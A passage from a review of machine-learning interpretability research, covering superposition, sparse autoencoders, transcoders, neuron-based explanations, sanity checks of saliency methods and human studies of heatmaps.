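The network recovers a single active feature exactly. When two features are active, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Both neurons are polysemantic, since all three features change the first neuron and two of them change the second.

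Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. A network that stored features 1 and 2 separately and always output 0 for feature 3 would have an average squared error of p. With the three overlapping directions, the squared error is 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, which gives an average of

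3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p²(1 + p)

For p = 0.05 this is about 0.004, a thirteenth of the error from ignoring a feature. Once p exceeds about 0.46, ignoring one feature gives the smaller error. Elhage and colleagues likewise found that their networks used superposition when features were rare. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one case in which a network had to store 400 features in 30 neurons.

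The toy model shows that superposition can happen and when it helps, but not how common it is in large networks. It also applies no ReLU to its hidden neurons, so they are more like the coordinates of a residual stream than the neurons of an MLP layer.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does store features as overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

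f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

The list f is usually much longer than x. Each entry gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec gives its direction. Training needs no labels and minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises feature activations so that most of them stay at zero. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. If a feature's true activation is 1, the value of f that minimises (1 − f)² + λf is 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ is 0.2. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

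In 2023, Anthropic researchers used this approach to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which were easier to describe than the neurons. But an autoencoder with the correct directions can still make errors. In the example with three features, suppose the autoencoder uses w₁, w₂ and w₃ both to read features and to rebuild the activation. When features 1 and 2 are active, it gives each a strength of 0.5 and rebuilds the activation as (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87).

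*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared features with neurons in a blind test. For each layer, raters saw 640 sets of images, each showing what activated a feature or a neuron, and judged whether they could interpret it. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret in every layer. The features came from autoencoders applied to the residual stream, so the "neurons" appear to be coordinates of that stream, and the result provides little evidence about MLP neurons.

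### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes activations at one point in the network, but not how a layer computes them. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, again with only a few active features. Each feature has an input direction e and an output direction d. For a layer input x, the feature's activation is a = max(0, x · e + c), where c is a bias, and the feature adds a · d to the predicted output.

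This makes it easy to calculate how one feature affects a later one. If a feature's activation a is 2, and its write direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the later feature's read direction, it adds 1 to the later feature's input. To trace such effects through a whole transformer, researchers hold the attention weights and the normalization divisors at their values for one prompt. They can then draw the features and their contributions to one another as an attribution graph. Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph doesn't explain how the model computes them. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) therefore trains additional transcoders for GPT-2's queries and keys. These transcoders explain each token's query or key with about 10 to 20 active features.

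In 2025, Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In their attribution graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. Both groups activated features that promote "Austin", though the graph also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention is stronger evidence for the intermediate step than the graph alone, because the graph describes the transcoders' approximation of the model rather than the model itself.

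*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* builds similar graphs for images. It estimates the effect of a feature u on the class logit m through a later feature d as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where u′ is the median value of u across the dataset. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the graph contained features for green in layers 0 to 5, for round shapes by layer 6 and for round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature appeared that was active only for Granny Smiths. When the researchers kept only the most important features and set the rest to their medians, they preserved an average of 94.1% of the model's class score, compared with 61.4% for circuits of neurons. The graphs merge all the patches of an image and skip over the attention layers, so they show which features lead to which, but not how attention moves information around the image.

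### What the learned features leave out

Reconstruction errors can do more damage than they seem to. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the residual stream at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction made a language model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Nanda replied that this seemed true but that it is difficult to convert prediction error into training computation accurately. Tracing a circuit requires reconstructions at many layers, which can degrade the model further. Researchers usually add the missing part back to the circuit's graph as an "error" node, which keeps the arithmetic correct but has no interpretation.

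The features also depend on training choices. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones. In another problem, called absorption, a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. For example, a feature for words that begin with "s" may stay off for "short" because a separate feature for "short" already includes that information. Someone who read only the first feature's description would expect it to be active for "short".

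In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts that were absent from their training data. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did worse than the ordinary probes on the new kinds of prompts. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The test suited probes because the team knew what to look for and had labelled examples. Autoencoders may still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label.

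### A retrained image classifier

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the early evidence for superposition and has since concluded that he misread it. He retrained InceptionV1 with existing architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original network, compared with 99–100% in the retrained one. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly interpretable. Smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

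This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks start combining unrelated concepts whenever they run short of neurons. Cammarata also re-examined the circuit that he and Chris Olah had used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature, but he now reports that none do. He knows of no other published circuit that fits the original description.

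He proposes that neurons grow by "recursive generalization", adding related cases as a tree adds branches. In a language model, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last cases might think they were unrelated.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older network, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) give more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons do. Bau and colleagues had found that AlexNet's neurons match concepts much better than random directions do, but random directions are a weaker baseline than principal components. Neither study tested the improved architecture.

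### Neurons in language models

Some earlier comparisons had also mistakenly treated the outputs of MLP layers as neurons, instead of the activations inside the layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" and "are". They scored each unit by attribution, kept those with the highest scores, and set the rest to their average values. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs. Inside an MLP layer, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations would change the computation. The outputs go into the residual stream, where no coordinate has this special role.

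Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features by replacing integrated gradients with a method based on layer-wise relevance propagation. About 200 neurons were then enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. In the task about cities, states and capitals, they found small groups of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and could change the answer by changing those neurons. So transcoders aren't necessary for finding the intermediate steps in the Dallas example.

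In the models behind the newest results, a neuron multiplies two numbers:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The first factor acts as a gate, and the second can be positive or negative. Cammarata therefore treats a neuron's positive and negative sides, or poles, separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

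*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed test in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9%.

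They then traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped cases with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron had a main mode related to Colorado and a rare one related to tornadoes. AI agents also ran experiments to write descriptions of the neurons. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching it off. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

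Shone and Dunlap started with what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. They used the Jacobian lens to read the neurons' output vectors, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron was active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. It added "John" in both cases, although the inputs seem unrelated. An automatic description of what activated the neuron didn't mention the name.

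The outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when Shone and Dunlap moved them to most other layers, which makes it easier to relate neurons across a network. Their results on factual recall suggest that a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable. But the 1% figure depends on the lens, which can miss concepts that don't correspond to tokens.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Compression is also more necessary in the residual stream, which has fewer coordinates than an MLP layer has neurons and is shared by every layer. If Linsefors is right, the toy model describes the residual stream well, and sparse autoencoders could be useful there even if MLP neurons need no decomposition.

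### Objections to the neuron results

The share of neurons with one job depends on what counts as one concept. Cammarata acknowledges this and says his percentages are only a rough guide. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Depending on how strict they are, a rater could count these as three concepts or as one, "steamship travel". A broad enough label will cover almost any set of examples, so the label also has to predict new ones. The 95% accuracy is easier to reach than it sounds, because the comparison was with random text. The description "US states" might distinguish passages about Colorado from random text almost as well as "Colorado" would, although it is wrong about Texas. In the harder simulation test, the descriptions failed to repair about a quarter of the recoverable damage.

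Another objection is that removing weak activations, as Tigges and colleagues did, could cause large errors on a few tokens while raising the average loss only slightly. If the loss starts at 2, a 2.9% rise is 0.058. The average would rise by the same amount if the loss stayed the same on 99% of tokens and rose by 5.8 on each of the other 1%, where the probability of the correct token would fall by a factor of about 330. Those rare tokens could be the ones an auditor cares about.

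inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Within each of the four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed nevertheless increased:

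| Model family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model that Tigges and colleagues used also has a "shared expert", which processes every token. They left it intact. When inneratom-ai counted its neurons too, the share kept under the original rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced that share to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. That may not hold for the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

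The results could also change with the text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes tests on gibberish, system prompts, made-up patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. These tests matter because interpretability is meant partly to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. They would also show whether a description of the neurons predicts anything that someone couldn't guess by reading the prompt.

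Nobody can read 286,000 neuron descriptions for each token, even if every one is accurate. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 because they asked a narrow question about singular and plural verbs, but whether a model deceives a user might depend on many interactions over thousands of tokens. Tigges and colleagues' results for individual neurons don't show how well the descriptions would work if they replaced thousands of neurons at once. Small errors could build up, as they do when researchers insert several autoencoders.

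### Training with sparse weights

Researchers can also train a network whose parts have fewer connections, instead of choosing units in a finished one. In 2025, Leo Gao and other OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few inputs and outputs. For each of several simple tasks, they removed every part of the model that the task didn't require and examined what was left.

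One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detected any quotation mark, and another distinguished single from double marks. An attention head used the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end. Circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Unlike a list of neuron descriptions, such a circuit shows how the parts work together.

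The main drawback is that making the weights sparser lowers a model's ability. Larger models improve the trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers could not go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. A sparse model also doesn't automatically explain the dense model that people use, and the researchers had only preliminary results from linking the two.

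### Experiments that could separate the views

Most of the disagreement about superposition concerns real data, where almost any two concepts may be related. Invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li avoid this problem because their details are random. Researchers could train modern transformers of several sizes on more of these facts than the models have MLP neurons. If neurons come to respond to new cases only when those are related to the old ones, each neuron should respond to people who share something, such as a birth city or a similar name. If the MLP layers use superposition, many neurons should affect the answers for arbitrary groups of people, and more of them should do so in smaller models.

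A network can distinguish far more people than it has neurons, even if each neuron represents a single interpretable property, because twenty on-off neurons have about a million combinations. The number of stored facts therefore wouldn't show by itself whether neurons or learned features are the right units. Researchers would need to switch neurons off and check which facts change.

A different experiment could show which units explain a large model better. Researchers would describe one model's MLP neurons, its transcoder features and, as a control, a set of random directions, using the same number of units and the same length of description for each. They would then replace the activations with values predicted from the descriptions and measure how much of the model's behaviour is preserved on texts that the people writing the descriptions had not chosen. The transcoder's error nodes and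 the neurons' weak activations would both count as unexplained. If neurons did as well as transcoder features, there would be little reason to train the transcoder. If both preserved grammar but failed on long reasoning, better descriptions of single units would probably not be enough, and researchers would have to explain how the units work together.

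## Testing the methods on random networks and known answers

Since nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary trained network, researchers have to test explanation methods indirectly. They can run a method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the results look as convincing as those for a trained network, they are not evidence of what the trained network learned. Researchers can also plant a known answer in the data and check whether the method finds it, or delete the parts of an input that the method ranks highest and see whether the output changes.

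### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues computed heatmaps for trained image classifiers, then replaced the learned weights with random numbers and computed the heatmaps again. They replaced the weights in stages, starting with the layers nearest the output and moving toward the input, with 17 stages for the classifier Inception v3.

Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. Its maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random, so a developer using it to look for a fault in the weights would see almost the same map with or without the fault.

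For integrated gradients and input × gradient, the correlation between the signed maps of the original and randomized networks fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird stayed visible for several more stages. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and two networks have the gradients (3, −2, 1, −4) and (−1, 5, −2, 3). Input × gradient gives (0, 0, 1, −4) and (0, 0, −2, 3). Each of the last two values changes sign between the networks, but a heatmap of absolute values highlights the same two pixels for both.

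In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks were no more accurate than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and integrated gradients still showed its shape. If a heatmap for a CT scan looked the same when the network had been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

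Some of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained network. A network with one convolutional layer and random weights shows why. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are on. That pattern, and therefore the gradient, is constant across a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map.

### Why the test can't rank methods

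Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight test disagreed with a test that removes parts of the image. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation picked out regions that mattered more to the output than those chosen by the gradient, input × gradient or integrated gradients, but they did worse than these three methods in the weight test.

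A method can do well in the weight test simply because its maps are noisy. One that returned new random noise every time would get a perfect score, since no two of its maps would be alike. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, so part of their good result may have nothing to do with the weights.

Randomizing the top layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, whatever its weights. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If two random weights drawn from the same normal distribution centred on zero multiply activations of 10 and 1, the smaller activation makes the larger contribution only about 6% of the time. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry much of the signal. Randomizing one layer therefore left the logits strongly correlated with their old values, and a faithful map should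 barely change in such a case.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation must depend on the weights, but they would use the test only to pass or fail methods, not to rank those that pass. Their argument about intact lower layers doesn't explain why guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same when the lower layers were random too.

The choice of images may explain part of that. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to name only one of them. The gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and the maps for a random network looked different. In a photograph of a single object, a map that traces every edge may look much like a map that marks the deciding object. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity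 checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that a method's result can vary greatly with the model and the task.

### Random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into learned features. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. Another language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then predicted, from the description alone, whether the marked words in a passage activated the feature.

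In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, and the scores dropped to near chance.

This control suggests why random networks do so well. Even a random network turns the token "cat" into the same vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "cat" and a language model can describe it correctly, even though training did not create the feature. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose with depth in trained networks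 but tended to stay low in random ones. The researchers claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders have found what trained models learned, not that autoencoders miss it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomized part of the autoencoder. In the version that did best, each feature's direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The descriptions of its features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder, and it worked just as well for editing facts.

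The limit of 0.8 still leaves considerable room for learning, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction. That is large for activations with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. When they fixed the weights that determine what activates each feature, only about 30% of the features had descriptions that scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores on these two tests therefore depend on training. A third test, which picks the single feature that best predicts a concept, gave 0.70 with or without learned directions. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

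### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from the film site IMDb through it and looked for correlations between its activations and whether a sentence was positive. Some were significant at the 5% level. At that level, about five in every 100 unrelated measurements will look significant by chance.

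A standard correction for multiple tests should remove those correlations. But a probe trained on the random network's activations also beat chance, and multiple testing doesn't explain that. A likely reason is that the activations still depend on which words a sentence contains, and some words are more common in negative reviews.

The paper therefore compares a trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. If B is the number of random networks,

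p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random versions at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than probes on random versions. In Pythia-160M, a probe predicted a place's coordinates from the input word vectors with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered the R² to about 0.38, whereas probes on the trained model's last layers did clearly better than probes on random ones.

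These results separate what a network computes from what was already in its input, which a comparison with guessing cannot do. They don't show that the other layers lack the information.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can use random networks to identify methods that find too much, but they need to know what is there to tell whether a method misses something. CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark for heatmaps, pairs computer-generated scenes of simple objects with questions about them, so researchers know which objects determine each answer. FunnyBirds uses artificial birds made of parts, such as beaks and wings, that researchers can remove one at a time.

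In such images, the planted answer is the object the network should use. If the network has learned a shortcut instead, a faithful heatmap will show the shortcut and receive a lower score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network with a blind strip doesn't have this problem, because its architecture prevents the strip from affecting the output.

For language models, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) provides common tasks for methods that search for circuits and for methods that locate a particular variable in the activations. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than neurons at locating variables.

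Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them. They trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on these activations and set each one to the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. When every feature was equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three recovered almost none, and one found just 3 of the 3,200, although they reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 67% of the variance.

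When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common. The most common features were active in about 6% of the activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. A feature that rare adds almost nothing to the average error, so training barely penalises missing it. This could matter for safety work, which may involve looking for behaviour that a model rarely shows.

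Heap and colleagues got better results with a smaller, easier artificial dataset, recovering planted features almost perfectly when the penalty on active features was within a certain range. Both experiments also assume that activations are sums of a few overlapping directions. If the neurons of an MLP layer don't store information this way, as Linsefors and Cammarata argue, neither experiment provides much evidence about them.

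### Deleting the highest-ranked inputs

Deletion tests evaluate a heatmap without a planted answer. Elisha and colleagues black out the 10% of pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and record the probability of the predicted class each time. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the percentage of pixels removed. If the probability drops sharply after the first step, the area is small, which suggests that the highest-ranked pixels were important to the prediction.

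As with occlusion, the network may also react to the unfamiliar black patches. If either of two inputs is enough to produce the output, a method that correctly credits both looks wrong until both are deleted. Methods such as occlusion compute their scores by deleting parts of the input, so for them a deletion test partly repeats the calculation it is meant to check.

Most deletion tests also track the probability of only one class. Suppose a network gives "husky" a probability of 0.7 and "Shih Tzu" 0.2. Deleting one region changes these to 0.35 and 0.1, and deleting another changes them to 0.35 and 0.5. An ordinary test treats the two regions as equally important, but only the second explains why the network chose one breed over the other. Elisha and colleagues therefore propose also measuring the difference between the two probabilities.

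ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and others introduced in 2019, deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on images with deleted pixels, the resulting patches are no longer unfamiliar to it.

Because ROAR retrains the network, however, it measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which may differ from what the original network used. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and the original network uses only x₁. A faithful method ranks x₁ first. After researchers delete x₁ and retrain, the new network learns to use x₂ and is just as accurate, so the faithful method appears to have failed. The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the label, as when a black patch has the outline of a bird. ROAR also requires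 training a new network for each combination of method and share of pixels deleted.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In a comparison published in August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods and eight networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. They measured faithfulness, accuracy in locating the object, stability, concentration and computing time.

They tested location in two ways. The pointing game counts how often the hottest pixel falls inside a box around the object. The boxes are large and usually central, so a random point succeeds 61% of the time. A stricter measure uses the object's exact outline and calculates what share of the total heat falls inside it. A random map scores 0.18. The researchers computed the stricter measure for only six methods, all based on gradients or feature maps:

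| Method | Pointing game, ResNet-50 | Pointing game, EfficientViT-B2 | Exact outline, ResNet-50 | Exact outline, EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Input × gradient | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

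Grad-CAM tied for first place on ResNet-50, the only convolutional network, but did worse than a random point on EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention. Across all eight networks, the methods' rankings in the pointing game had an average correlation of 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the correlation was 0.17. A method's success on a convolutional network therefore gives little reason to expect it to do well on a new transformer.

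The exact outlines also show that the pointing game is a lenient test. On MaxViT, Grad-CAM's hottest pixel was in the box every time, but only 60% of its heat was on the object, and that was the highest share for any method on any network. A low share isn't always a fault in the method, because a network may really use the background.

The first measure of faithfulness could not separate the methods. For each image, the researchers altered 20 random sets of 224 pixels and checked whether the output changed more for sets with higher attribution scores. The average correlations were between −0.07 and 0.09 and did not differ significantly between methods (p = 0.57). Each set covered less than half a percent of the image, so the output may hardly have changed. Larger sets could give a clearer result. A second measure came closer to separating the methods, but it gave Grad-CAM a positive score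 on ResNet-50 and a negative one on MaxViT.

A stable method isn't necessarily useful, since one that gave every image the same map would be perfectly stable. Attention rollout's maps changed least when the researchers added slight noise to the image, but they were spread thinly over the whole picture. Slower methods weren't reliably better. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image, while SmoothGrad took about 0.02 seconds and had the best average rank in the pointing game.

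The networks ranged from about 9 million to 88 million weights, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size. For example, Grad-CAM scored 0.70 on the smaller of two EfficientViT models and 0.55 on the larger, and size may account for some of that gap. The researchers also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, which discards the signs. For integrated gradients, it was the signs that distinguished trained from random networks in the weight test.

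### Changing the explanation but not the output

Other researchers have made slight changes to images that leave the network's output the same but completely change the heatmap. *Dead Salmons* cites work from 2019 in which researchers could change the attribution map almost at will.

A function of one variable shows how this can happen:

f(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x)

The output is never more than 0.001 away from x, but the slope is 1 + 10 · cos(10,000x), which swings between 11 and −9. Moving x from 0 to 0.0003 changes the output by about 0.0004 and the slope from 11 to almost −9. The gradient is correct at both points, but it doesn't predict how the output changes when x moves by a larger amount. A company that chose which images to show an auditor could in principle select or alter them so that the heatmaps hid a feature the network relies on.

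### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such problems into four kinds, which call for different remedies.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests | Correlations with sentiment in a random BERT |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | A small automaton for a network that has learned a rule imperfectly |
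| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | The same attribution score for a function that rises and one that falls |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The researchers measure one thing and draw a conclusion about another | A probe can detect the tense of a sentence, so the network must use it |

More data and proper statistics reduce estimation error, and comparisons with random networks reveal many mismatches. Neither solves non-identifiability, because the competing explanations would fit equally well even with unlimited data of the same kind.

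For methods that only observe a network, such as probes, the paper traces this mainly to underspecification, meaning that the observations fit too many explanations. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation. A probe can put all its weight on the first, all on the second, or half on each, and its accuracy will be the same. Researchers can narrow the choice by allowing only certain explanations, such as those that use the fewest neurons, but in this example they would still have to choose between the first neuron alone and the second alone.

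Interventions can tell the two neurons apart, but they run into overdetermination, where a network has several pathways and each is enough to produce the output. In the paper's example, an input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Researchers look for a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking that the output stays the same. A alone passes, B alone passes, and so do both together. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. But the three circuits make different predictions if someone sets one component to 1 while the input is 0:

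| Experiment | Network | Circuit with A | Circuit with B | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, no change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components matches the network in every row. Adding interventions can only rule explanations out, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the pathways, and some pathways may matter only for certain inputs. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report all the circuits that fit, not just the one their search returned.

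## What explanations do for people and for model audits

An explanation can pass every technical test and still not help the person who reads it. A doctor looking at a heatmap has to decide whether to accept the network's diagnosis, and an auditor has to find a model's faults before they do harm. Researchers have run many experiments on decisions like the doctor's, but most of the evidence on audits comes from individual cases.

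### Judging and predicting a classifier

For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 950 people online to judge explanations of bird and object classifiers. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. When shown Grad-CAM heatmaps for birds, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

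At those rates, the heatmaps hardly help people filter out errors. If a classifier is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, users would accept 579 of its correct predictions and 134 of its wrong ones. Of the predictions they accepted, 81% would be correct, compared with 80% if they had accepted everything.

In a second task, participants saw heatmaps for four possible classes, without the class names, and chose the one they thought was correct. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Participants still wanted explanations, and on average would switch to a classifier without them only if it was 6.2% more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk ones.

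Kim and colleagues attribute people's acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, so people may accept most of a classifier's predictions even without them.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) did include such a group. Its 1,150 participants studied images together with a classifier's predictions, then tried to predict its output on new images. Some saw heatmaps while learning, but nobody saw them during the test. One control group saw maps of visually striking regions, unrelated to the classifier. The table shows average accuracy over three sessions, where guessing would give 50%.

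| Shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

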